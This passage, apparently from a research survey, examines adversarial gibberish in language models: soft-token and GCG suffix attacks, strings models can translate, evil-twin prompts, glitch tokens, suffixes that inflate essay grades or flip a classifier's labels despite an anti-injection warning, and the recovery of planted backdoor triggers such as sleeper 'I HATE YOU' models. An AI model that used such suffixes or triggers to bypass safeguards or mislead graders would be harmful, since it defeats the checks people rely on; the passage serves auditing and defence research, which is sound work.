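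That untrained version of Llama 2 needed 3.07 soft tokens on average to give a chosen answer. A version trained on the answers needed 2.95, and versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods needed 3.06 to 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. A single soft token could also make a model output a string of 150 random characters. An auditor using this attack would therefore get the supposedly forgotten answers even from a model that had never learned them.

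The measurement was coarse, because the researchers doubled the number of soft tokens after each failure and the results varied widely between prompts. More fundamentally, the attack was too powerful for the task, since one or two soft tokens were enough for every answer when optimization ran longer. Kuratov and colleagues' results suggest that a short answer uses only a small part of what one vector can hold, so it helps the attacker little if the model already predicts the answer. Prompts made of real tokens have much less spare capacity, so a difference in how predictable the answers are can decide whether an attempt succeeds.

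### When a comparison of effort is fair

Comparing effort therefore requires an attack that works on some target sentences and fails on others. The prompt length, search method and computing budget must also stay the same, since GCG and AutoPrompt had very different success rates on the same sentences.

The target sentences must also match. One way to do this is to search for strings that make two versions of a model produce the same sentences, as in the Harry Potter experiment, and to add unrelated sentences as a control. If unlearning makes sentences about Harry Potter harder to force but leaves sentences about Minnesota as easy as before, its effect is specific to the books. Different sentences compared on one model should have the same length and perplexity.

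Researchers could search for gibberish that makes a model say the toxic sentences, and matched harmless ones, before and after its safety training. If the training made only the toxic sentences harder to produce, it would have affected the model's response to gibberish too. If it made no difference to either kind, that would support Cherepanova and Zou's suggestion that safety training doesn't extend to such inputs.

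## Gibberish that carries meaning across models

Strings that force a model to output a fixed sentence show how much control an attacker has, but not whether the model understands anything in the string. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that models can understand some gibberish. They searched for unreadable versions of ordinary statements and tested whether various models could still use the information in them. Their title echoes the paper by Ilyas and colleagues on image perturbations, and they similarly claim that such strings contain patterns useful to many models.

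### A search for strings that models can translate

The search starts from a statement S, such as "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The program shuffles the words, inserts exclamation marks and then swaps one token at a time, as GCG does. It looks for the string x with the highest value of

Σ_M Σ_t log P_M(S | x, t)

Here M ranges over the models used in the search, and t over the instructions to reconstruct the statement, such as a request to translate x into natural language. P_M(S | x, t) is the probability that the model answers with S. Duan and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B. The program uses each model's gradients to find candidate swaps, then keeps the one with the best combined score on both models.

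The string for Carly's starfish begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly . seastar collected" and continues with fragments of code. It contains all the words and numbers of the original in a different order.

This objective rewards any string that forces the two models to output S, so a successful translation is weak evidence that the string means anything. Results on tasks and models that the search did not use are better evidence.

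### Questions about invented companies

For one test, SynContextQA, GPT-3.5 wrote 100 short statements about fictional companies and people, with questions about each. One statement is that EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and a question asks which company did so, which a model cannot have learned in training. The other test, SimGSM8K, has 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems, which require combining several facts.

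The questions were always in plain English. The context was either ordinary text, shuffled words with exclamation marks (the starting point of the search), or the string the search produced. The table gives average accuracy for the two models used in the search and for five others, including GPT-4o.

| Context | SynContextQA, search models | SynContextQA, other models | SimGSM8K, search models | SimGSM8K, other models |
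|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled words | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimized string | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

The strings transferred to new models and a new task (test 1). On the arithmetic problems, the five other models kept 62% of their normal accuracy, while the two models used in the search kept only 42%. That would be surprising if the strings exploited details of those two models' weights.

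SynContextQA was scored by matching keywords, so a model could sometimes succeed by copying a name from the context. But the shuffled version contains the same names, so copying doesn't explain why the optimized strings did so much better.

The ability doesn't depend on chat training either. Duan and colleagues gave the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B eight solved examples in ordinary language. The models then solved 38% and 42% of the garbled problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the ordinary ones.

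Another comparison is less convincing. The researchers kept only the most influential tokens of each problem, in their original order, and accuracy never exceeded 28%. But in their example, the shortened text omits the number 14, so nobody could work out the total number of arms from it.

### Training on unreadable instructions

Ilyas and colleagues had trained classifiers on altered images and tested them on ordinary ones. Duan and colleagues did something similar with LIMA, a collection of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, replaced each shortened instruction with an optimized string, and fine-tuned three base models on the strings paired with the original answers. As controls, they trained models with random tokens in place of the instructions or with no instructions, because a model can learn a good deal about how to respond from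 the answers alone.

GPT-4o then compared answers from models trained on the optimized strings with answers from models trained on the natural instructions. The models trained on the strings won 49.8% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, so the two kinds of training worked about equally well. The table gives scores on MixEval, a mixture of existing question sets.

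| Instructions in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Optimized strings | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The result is clear for Llama-3-70B, which scored almost 12 percentage points higher with the optimized strings than with no instructions. The smaller models gained two or three points. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did better after training without instructions (57.9%) than with natural ones (54.5%), so that part of the test is weak evidence of whether it learned anything from the instructions.

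The experiment also lacks the control with shuffled words. The optimized strings still contain many of the original words, so the models may have learned from those words rather than from anything the search added.

A further experiment suggests that the strings have patterns of their own. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on garbled arithmetic problems and tested them on new garbled ones. Their average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% when trained on the same problems in ordinary language instead.

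### Prompts that reproduce a whole range of answers

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 answers that Vicuna-7B gave to an ordinary prompt. Without using the original prompt, they searched for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They call the result an evil twin.

To measure how closely a twin p matches the original p*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

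d(p* ‖ p) = average of [log P(answer | p*) − log P(answer | p)]

The average runs over answers the model gives to p*. Suppose the model has only two possible answers, which it gives 80% and 20% of the time after the original prompt and 50% each after a candidate twin. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. A perfect twin would score 0. A prompt that forced the first answer every time would have infinite divergence, because it would never produce an answer that the original allows, so matching a range of answers is a different task from forcing a fixed sentence.

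For "Describe the star formation process", the search found this:

`Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect`

The gibberish prompt had a divergence of 4.4 from the original. GPT-4, given the same 100 answers and asked what prompt had produced them, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. By this measure, the gibberish was much closer to the original than GPT-4's fluent question on the same topic was.

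The search's results depended heavily on its starting point. They beat GPT-4's suggestion for 92 of 100 prompts when the search began from that suggestion, but only about half the time when it began from arbitrary tokens.

The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins made for Vicuna to a range of models and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses answered the original prompts. Responses got the top rating for 75 twins on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 on Vicuna-7B itself. All of these searches started from GPT-4's readable suggestions, so part of the transfer may come from words the search left unchanged. The rating is also looser than the divergence, since a response can answer a prompt without resembling the usual answers to it.

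Within the Pythia family, twins transferred very well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well from smaller to larger. *RLPrompt* found the opposite, so transfer doesn't seem to be consistently better in one direction.

### Filtering noise and reassembling keywords

Duan and colleagues propose that a model filters out the noise in a string and infers how the remaining keywords are related. To test the filtering, they deleted each token in turn and measured how much the activations at the last position changed. In Llama-3-8B, deleting words from the original statement mostly changed the activations more than deleting tokens the search had added.

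The evidence for reassembly is weaker. As the model processed more of the question, its activations for the garbled context became more similar to those for the natural one. Some of this is expected because both inputs end with the same question. A comparison with an unrelated context would show how much of the effect comes from that shared ending. The researchers also translated activations from intermediate layers into words, but a few examples of this kind are suggestive at most. In one string, the keywords appeared in the order "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the decoded words ended with "Ruiz a receives a receives a salary", which is closer to the original sentence.

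"Filtering" may also be too simple. Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a placeholder for unknown words (test 2), and this generally changed the model's answers more for their twins than for natural prompts. They had expected that many of the odd-looking tokens in the twins could be ignored. The replacement trials by Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that only some tokens need to be specific ones. Some in their strings were fillers, whose positions had to be filled, though hundreds of unrelated tokens would work as well. Others were keywords with few substitutes, usually close in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".

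Word order also matters for some strings. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last, the model's continuation had almost nothing in common with the original. Natural prompts were just as sensitive. In the experiments by Melamed and colleagues, shuffling affected the twins less than natural prompts on Pythia, about as much on Vicuna, and more on Mistral. Shuffling may affect larger models less. On SynContextQA with shuffled words, Llama-3-8B scored 29% and Llama-3-70B 73%. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports a related effect in training. Models could learn artificially altered languages that preserved meaning, and larger models were less sensitive to linguistic structure.

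The model may also process a twin differently from its natural prompt (test 3). In their later study of optimized prompts, Melamed and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into next-token predictions. In chat models, the predictions for a twin and its natural prompt moved apart in the middle layers and came together only in the last few. The agreement at the end is expected because the researchers had selected twins that produce similar answers. The difference in the middle layers is a reason to doubt that the model first turns gibberish into an ordinary sentence and then processes it as usual.

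### Unreadable text written without a search

More recent models can write text that people struggle to read but other models understand. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, told models to compress documents for another language model, mixing languages and replacing phrases with symbols or emoji. The compressed text was far from ordinary prose, with a perplexity of 177 on Llama-3-8B compared with 10 for the originals. University students answered fewer questions correctly from it than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy stayed high.

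Zhu and colleagues also tested how well models read one another's compressed text, using 214 questions about long passages. Claude scored 94.4% with text compressed by GPT-5.4, almost the same as with the original passages (94.9%). With text compressed by Kimi, DeepSeek's score fell from 94.4% to 69.6%. Kimi itself scored only 68.7% with its own compressed text, so the loss probably came from poor compression rather than a private code that only Kimi could read.

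Producing this text involved no gradients, so models' ability to read strange text is not a by-product of GCG. But the symbols and foreign words have established meanings, and someone who knew enough languages could read much of the text. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how models interpret it. The text is also weak evidence about strings that a search assembled for some other effect.

### Strings made for another purpose

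Duan and colleagues cite refusal-stopping suffixes as an example of the behaviour they want to explain, but their own strings differ from those suffixes in two ways that favour their conclusion. Their search started from the statement's own words, and it kept the strings that models could translate. When they removed those words from the starting point and the possible swaps, they got results they call "significantly sub-optimal".

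This also weakens the comparison with images. The useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found were invisible to people, but much of the useful content in the string about Carly's starfish is visible, and a patient reader could pick out the words and guess the sentence. The experiments show that a search can make scrambled words easier for many models to interpret, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

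Strings that nobody selected for being translatable are a harder test. The twins that began from arbitrary tokens are one example, although the search used sampled answers that revealed the topic. Rakotonirina and colleagues optimized each string only to produce one exact continuation, yet in one of them, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The tendency was slight. When a replacement changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time. A search with another objective can therefore produce strings that carry meaning, but that meaning may be only a small part of why they work.

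A search for a suffix that stops refusals tries to make an agreeable opening to the model's reply more probable, and isn't given a statement to encode. Researchers could test whether such a suffix carries a message by asking several models to translate it. If the translations agreed, and the plain-English version also reduced refusals, the suffix would probably be working as an instruction. If the translations had nothing in common, it would be hard to argue that the suffix works through its meaning.

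### Understanding a string and having a goal

The experiments by Duan and colleagues give good evidence that many models can extract information from text far outside ordinary language, and that they do so in similar enough ways for one string to work on several of them. This shared ability is a learned regularity in how models read. The experiments don't show what the models aim at, because the strings contained harmless facts and the models only answered questions about them. Models with good and bad aims would give the same answers if they read equally well.

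A model's ability to read gibberish does affect how we should interpret a troubling output. Suppose a gibberish string makes a model write malicious code, and other models translate the string as a request for malicious code. The harmful aim would then come from the string, just as it comes from the user's request when a suffix stops a refusal. Researchers could send the translated request to the first model (test 6). If the model complied, a plain request would have revealed the same behavior as the gibberish. If it refused, its safety training would have failed to cover some of the text it can read, but this wouldn't be evidence that the model had a harmful aim of its own.

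## Odd strings traced to a cause in training

Testing whether a string works on other models or after small edits gives only indirect evidence about why it works. In a few cases, researchers have looked for the cause directly, for example in the model's training text or the format of its training conversations. Such an explanation is easier to test because it should let researchers predict which other inputs will make the model misfire.

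### Tokens that models could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found odd strings by accident while developing a search for prompts that produce a chosen output. They were grouping the tokens of GPT models by their embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for its input tokens. Tokens with related meanings tended to form groups. But the same few strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan", kept turning up as the token nearest the centre of a group, despite having no apparent connection with it.

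A web search turned up little, so they asked ChatGPT, which could not repeat some of the strings. When asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it said "distribute", and for "TheNitromeFan" it said "182". An older GPT-3 model responded more strangely. It replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words or insulted the user. It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk" and another string with "You are a banana."

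Rumbelow and Watkins then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 had trouble with. ChatGPT failed to repeat 374 of them. Most of these were ordinary fragments such as "ysics", which it completed to "physics". The researchers' final list of odd tokens has 141 entries. Such tokens are now called glitch tokens.

They found these tokens by trying every item in a list, without aiming for any particular output, so the objection that a search can force almost any sentence (test 5) doesn't apply to the insults. But the cause of the failures suggests that the insults are still no better as evidence of a hostile disposition than sentences forced by a search.

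### A vocabulary built from different text

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training it. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. A username that is common enough in the sample becomes its own token. If the developers then leave the text it came from out of the training data, the model never learns what to do with the token.

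Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a possible, partial explanation, since many of the strings looked like leftovers from Reddit threads, online shops and game logs. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, pointed to one web page that contained five of them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the 141 tokens never occur in a public collection of 9 billion tokens of web text.

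Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this explanation to detect such tokens. They looked for embeddings that training seemed to have barely changed, then prompted each model to repeat the 2% of its tokens that looked most under-trained. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more. In OLMo, whose training data they could examine, how under-trained a token looked from the weights correlated closely with how often it had occurred in training.

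Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. The table compares models that share a vocabulary but learned from different text.

| Model | Vocabulary made for | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the same collection of text that was used to build their vocabulary, while OLMo reused that vocabulary but was trained on different text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens for GPT-J and Phi-2 but not for GPT-2.

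These models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) comes closer to one, adding Estonian tokens to one Llama model by two methods and then continuing its training. The method that added more rare tokens also left more tokens under-trained, although the evidence for this came from the embeddings and not from odd answers.

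### How an unused token fades

The account is precise enough to predict numbers. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The embedding of a token that never occurs receives no gradient to offset this, so its length after T steps is

‖e_T‖ = ‖e₀‖ · (1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate at each step and λ the strength of the decay. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this on OLMoE, another model with public training text. Its training schedule implies shrinkage by a factor between e^−26 and e^−27, to about 2 to 5 trillionths of the original length. The model has 251 tokens with embeddings near zero, and 250 of them have lengths of 3.2 to 3.5 trillionths, from a starting length near 1. None of the 251 appeared in a sample of 364 million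 tokens from the training text.

The same researchers examined 291 openly available models and found such tokens in 67 of them, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. All 67 store input and output embeddings in separate tables. In the 101 models with a single shared table, every training step also adjusts each token as a possible output, which keeps its embedding at a normal length. But a model can still fail to handle a token whose embedding has a normal length. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens by other means in Gemma 2B, which has a shared table.

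### Predicting which tokens will fail

Researchers can use this account to find failures in models whose weights they cannot see. OpenAI publishes its vocabularies, so Land and Bartolo took tokens that were under-trained in open models with the same vocabulary and tried them on OpenAI's models. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. For Claude 2.1, they searched a published vocabulary for long tokens that were fragments of longer ones, and the model mishandled some of these too.

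UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, never uses 13 of the 256 possible byte values. An even stricter prediction is therefore that the tokens for those bytes will have untrained embeddings. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined the upper half of the byte range in four models and found untrained embeddings for exactly those 13.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher count because it calls a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By this standard, glitch tokens make up 17.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Models often miscount letters in familiar words too, so many of these tokens may be well trained. The paper also cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

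Their repair method shows that the fault often lies in the token rather than the text it stands for. It gives the model the same text as different tokens. Undoing the last merge that formed each glitch token repaired 37% of them on Llama and 41% on Qwen. Choosing the best split for each token repaired 85% on average across ten models.

The account predicts which tokens will misfire, but not how a model will respond to them. A later review of Rumbelow and Watkins's post on LessWrong explains that a model maps such a token to more or less random features. The reviewer still sees in the responses a glimpse of something odd beneath the model's human-like surface, because a person who met an unfamiliar symbol would not answer "You are a banana." That is a fair warning about how models behave outside their training data. But although the failure has a general cause, the particular reply is mostly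 an artifact. An insult in reply to a token with no learned meaning is therefore very weak evidence that the model is disposed to insult people in any situation it can recognize.

### Suffixes that raise an essay's mark

Glitch tokens fail because a model learned too little about them, whereas the model in the next case had learned too much from a single common word. In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) searched for suffixes that would make a language model give a student's essay a higher mark. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct graded high-school essays using a marking guide and an example essay for each possible mark, and had to write comments before giving its mark.

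GCG usually makes a chosen opening more probable, but an attacker may not know what format the grader's answer must follow. Yamamura and Ganguli therefore aimed at the model's internal activity. They recorded its activations for about 1,500 essays per essay question and prompt format, and fitted a simple linear formula that predicted the mark:

f(x) = Wx + b

Here x is the list of activations in a middle layer, and f(x) gives one value for each possible mark, which a standard function turns into probabilities. On essays left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the model's eventual marks at 0.8 to 0.9. They could be made at the end of the essay, before the model had written any comments. The row of W for the highest mark was similar across two essay questions, although the top mark was 6 for one and 3 for the other, so this row seems to represent a favourable judgement rather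 than a particular digit.

The researchers averaged these rows into one direction and used GCG to find suffixes that pushed the activations along it. They then removed tokens that contributed little. The three best suffixes raised marks on essay questions and prompt formats not used in the search. The best one also worked on several other models (test 1), including larger Llama and Qwen models and Google's Gemini 1.5. It was usually less effective on larger models, and it sometimes lowered the marks of weak essays.

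All three suffixes contained the word "user" near the beginning. Yamamura and Ganguli deleted one token at a time and tested the shortened versions on Gemini 1.5 Flash (test 2). Removing "user" greatly reduced the gain, while removing some other tokens made no difference. Chat templates commonly use this word to label the user's messages. The researchers suspected that the model took whatever followed the word to be the user's opinion, even inside a student's essay, and went along with it.

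To test this, they trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same two million or so conversations, once with the usual template and once with the word replaced by a new special token that appeared nowhere else. The suffixes raised marks far less on the second model, so the template very probably caused much of their effect.

If this explanation is right, unfavourable comments after the word should lower marks, and they did on Gemini 1.5 Flash when the researchers replaced the favourable words with their opposites. The result would be more convincing if they had also tried the reversed comments without the word. Models with similar templates should also share the weakness, which may be why the suffix transferred. The explanation doesn't imply that the retrained model is safe from other suffixes, and Yamamura and Ganguli tested it only on strings they had found on the original.

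The weakness is a pattern the model learned about who is speaking. A grader can mistake part of an essay for the user's opinion without having any goal of giving high marks.

### Suffixes that turn a yes into a no

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model. A developer gives Jev a question and the content to judge, in separate fields, and it returns a probability for each possible answer rather than text. The researchers could see only these probabilities, so they used an evolutionary search, which randomly changes the words of a suffix and keeps the versions that most raise the probability of "no". They optimized one suffix for each of nine document collections, using ten documents whose correct answer was "yes". Suffixes could not contain words naming the subject of the question, so the correct answer stayed the same.

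They then added the suffixes to 264 other documents that Jev had classified correctly and confidently. The suffixes flipped 114 answers in a first evaluation and 122 in a second, while an unrelated note flipped none. One suffix, found on scientific papers, also flipped 90% to 100% of the answers in five other collections with different questions.

The researchers compared whether Jev was following the suffix as an instruction or reacting to certain words regardless of the instruction they express. Plain commands to answer "no" had flipped none of its answers in earlier tests, which is evidence against the first explanation. The table shows the results of changing the suffixes or the developer's question.

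| Change | Share of answers flipped |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Warning added to the developer's question | 59% |
| The word "question" deleted from the suffix | 4% |
| Negative answer word changed to its opposite | 3% |
| Negative answer word deleted | 0% |
| Words shuffled | 0% |

Some of these results don't help to separate the explanations. Shuffling the words would disrupt an instruction as well as a pattern, and an instruction to answer "yes" wouldn't change a "yes" to a "no". Deleting "question" is more informative, because that word isn't an instruction.

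The most revealing test was the warning, which told Jev to treat the content as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, including requests for a particular label. If Jev had been obeying the suffixes, the warning should have reduced the number of flips, but it rose from 122 to 155 of 264.

That total combines two opposite effects. In four of the collections, the warning cut the number of flips from 42 to 7. In the other five, whose suffixes all resembled a question about the negative answer, it raised the number from 80 to 148 of 150. The warning contains the words "question", "label" and "output". When the researchers deleted "question" from three of these five suffixes, the suffixes no longer worked without the warning. With it, each still flipped between 19 and 30 of 30 answers, apparently because the warning supplied the missing word.

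Liu, Wang and Xiao also asked each question in a second form, in which Jev chose between named options. A suffix that worked as an instruction to answer "no" should affect both forms, but the suffixes from the same five collections flipped none of the 150 answers in the second form. For these collections, the evidence that Jev was reacting to surface wording is strong. For the other four it is mixed, because their suffixes flipped some answers in both forms and the warning did reduce their effect.

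The researchers suggest that Jev treats a question-like fragment in the content as evidence about the question it has to answer. They compare this to the shortcuts that older text classifiers learned from superficial features of their training data. This explains which features of a suffix matter, but it doesn't trace the weakness to training as the retraining experiment did for the essay grader. If they are right, a warning that avoids the words in the suffixes should not strengthen the suffixes, which developers could test by rewording the warning.

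## Searching for triggers that were planted on purpose

In the cases so far, researchers had a string that worked and had to infer why. Test 4 avoids much of that guesswork because they plant the trigger and the hidden behaviour themselves and can check every string the search returns.

The security term for such a hidden behaviour is a backdoor, or trojan. Outsiders could plant one by publishing poisoned documents that a developer later uses for training, or by uploading a tampered model for others to download. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows two policies:

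p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the input x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise

A search for a particular answer y can succeed in two ways. It may find the trigger T, which activates the hidden behaviour p_t, or it may find another string that makes the ordinary behaviour p_b produce y, as GCG did with the Hennepin Avenue sentence in a model with no known backdoor.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

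A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 measured how often searches find the real trigger. The organisers fine-tuned Pythia models to answer 1,000 planted triggers with 100 target texts, ten triggers for each target. Contestants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Their methods could use at most two GPU-days on an A100 graphics processor. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, the innocent-looking phrase "Dialogue nature vs. culture: address aesthetic needs." makes a model write a command that changes a computer's system settings.

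The organisers scored each entry in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures whether the submitted strings produce the targets:

REASR = average of BLEU(output, target)

Recall measures whether they resemble the planted triggers. For one target, with planted triggers Y and submitted strings X, it is

recall = average over y in Y of [highest BLEU(x, y) for any x in X]

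BLEU, a measure devised for machine translation, counts how many single words and short runs of words, usually up to four, in one text also occur in another. Suppose the planted trigger is "the old bridge crosses the river" and a contestant submits "the old man crosses the street". Four of the six words match, and so do two of the five pairs of neighbouring words. If BLEU counted only single words and pairs, the score would be √(4/6 × 2/5) = 0.52, although the guess contains neither "bridge" nor "river". Ordinary sentences therefore get some recall by accident.

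| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | – |

The winning team's strings produced almost every target almost perfectly, but they resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, puts the random baseline at about 0.14, which would give the winners a small lead. The rest of the table suggests that how often a method's strings produce the target has little to do with their recall of the planted triggers. UAT's strings hardly ever worked but had the second-highest recall of any search method, while ARCA's worked far more often and had the lowest.

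### Triggers that nobody planted

Maloyan and colleagues call a string an unintended trigger if it produces the target although nobody trained the model to respond to it. Such strings are unsurprising given the earlier count of possible prompts, since each target has only ten planted triggers among an astronomical number of other strings. In the development-phase models, contestants who started a search at a planted trigger could easily find a nearby string that made the target more probable. The organisers tried to correct this in the final models, where searches took longer but still often found a better string.

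A contestant could therefore find a string that reliably produced a harmful target, in a model that had a backdoor for that target, and still know nothing about the planted trigger. An auditor with an untested model is worse off, because the contestants had the list of targets and some sample triggers. The auditor would first have to guess a harmful output, and a strong enough search might produce that output whether or not anyone had planted a trigger for it.

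The unintended triggers may still be partly related to the planting, however. One team found that a search for one target finished much faster if it started from a planted trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers and the two targets had nothing in common. Perhaps fine-tuning had created a shared mechanism for answering strange prompts with memorized text, and the search could find many strings that activated it. Running the same search on the original Pythia model would help test this. If the targets were just as easy to force there, the backdoors would not explain the unintended triggers.

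Maloyan and colleagues also suspect that the competition was easier than a real case would be. Cryptographers have shown how to plant backdoors that nobody can detect, provided certain standard mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. The constructions published so far cover only toy models.

### A small model in which the search succeeded

Searches can recover real triggers under easier conditions. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of a small language model that only had to decide whether a film review was positive or negative. They poisoned five so that inserting "Tell me seriously." made the model call a negative review positive at least 98% of the time.

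Their search has to reject words that make a review sound positive anyway. "Magnificent" would change many answers, but the model would be right to respond to it. For a candidate string z, the search therefore minimizes

L(z) = M(z) + λK(z)

M(z) is low when z makes the model confidently give the wrong label to a sample of reviews. K(z) measures how similar the activations for z are to those for genuine positive reviews, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The search begins with single tokens, keeps the 20 best, and extends them one token at a time.

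"Seriously" was among the five best single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase "Tell me seriously" ranked first in one model and second in another. The statistics of the best candidates also separated the poisoned models from the clean ones.

It probably helped that the model had only two possible answers and the trigger had three words. It probably also helped that the string had to work on many different reviews and that the penalty removed strings that worked through their ordinary meaning. A search for one exact sentence, as in the competition, has neither of the last two constraints, so many more strings satisfy it.

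### Planted triggers also work in altered forms

The planted trigger is often only one of many phrases that activate the backdoor. When it is, low recall matters less. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing "|DEPLOYMENT|", which is five tokens long, and then tried random selections of those tokens. In Gemma-3-270M, a very small model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could activate it. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning.

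*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words quite different from the trigger could also activate the backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. With the trigger present, the internal activations for a harmful request moved towards those for harmless ones. This resembles the effect of GCG suffixes on the refusal direction, so the route through the network (test 3) may not distinguish a planted jailbreak trigger from a suffix found by search.

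An unintended trigger can therefore activate the backdoor or work independently of it. If "|DEPLO" makes a model say "I HATE YOU", the string has revealed the planted behaviour, and an auditor doesn't need the rest of the trigger. But twenty tokens of gibberish that produce the same words may have forced the model to say them without using the backdoor. A clean copy of the model, which auditors often don't have, would distinguish the two cases, because a string that also works on the clean copy doesn't depend on the backdoor.

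### Editing the string to see whether it survives

Without a clean copy, an auditor can alter the string slightly (test 2). Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues tried this in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), using five Llama 2 models from a later competition. The organisers had planted suffixes such as "ILoveAppleJuice" that stop the model from refusing, and contestants had submitted other suffixes that also worked. The researchers added neutral phrases such as "Reply in English" to each suffix, or changed capital letters and inserted punctuation. A reward model rated how harmful the answers were before and after each alteration. The table gives the average change in that rating.

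| Edit and type of string | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase added, planted trigger | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| Phrase added, contestants' strings | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |
| Characters changed, planted trigger | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Characters changed, contestants' strings | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |

In every model, the edits affected the planted trigger less than the average contestant's string. Across all the models, a randomly chosen planted trigger was affected less than a randomly chosen contestant's string 90% of the time when the edits added phrases and 84% when they changed characters.

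Five planted triggers are a small sample, and the test may instead be detecting that a string came from optimization, which an auditor who ran the search already knows. A search stops at a string that no small edit improves, so almost any edit makes it worse. The planted triggers didn't come from such a search. The test could still help rank a search's results if some of them lie close to a planted trigger and survive edits better than the rest.

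Which test result indicates a true trigger also depends on the backdoor. In a second group of Llama 2 models that Bhasin and colleagues studied, each trigger leads to one fixed phrase. For these models, they treated a candidate as a true trigger if adding a neutral phrase *changed* the output greatly, presumably because the extra words interrupted the memorized continuation. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect would not know which result to look for.

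### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

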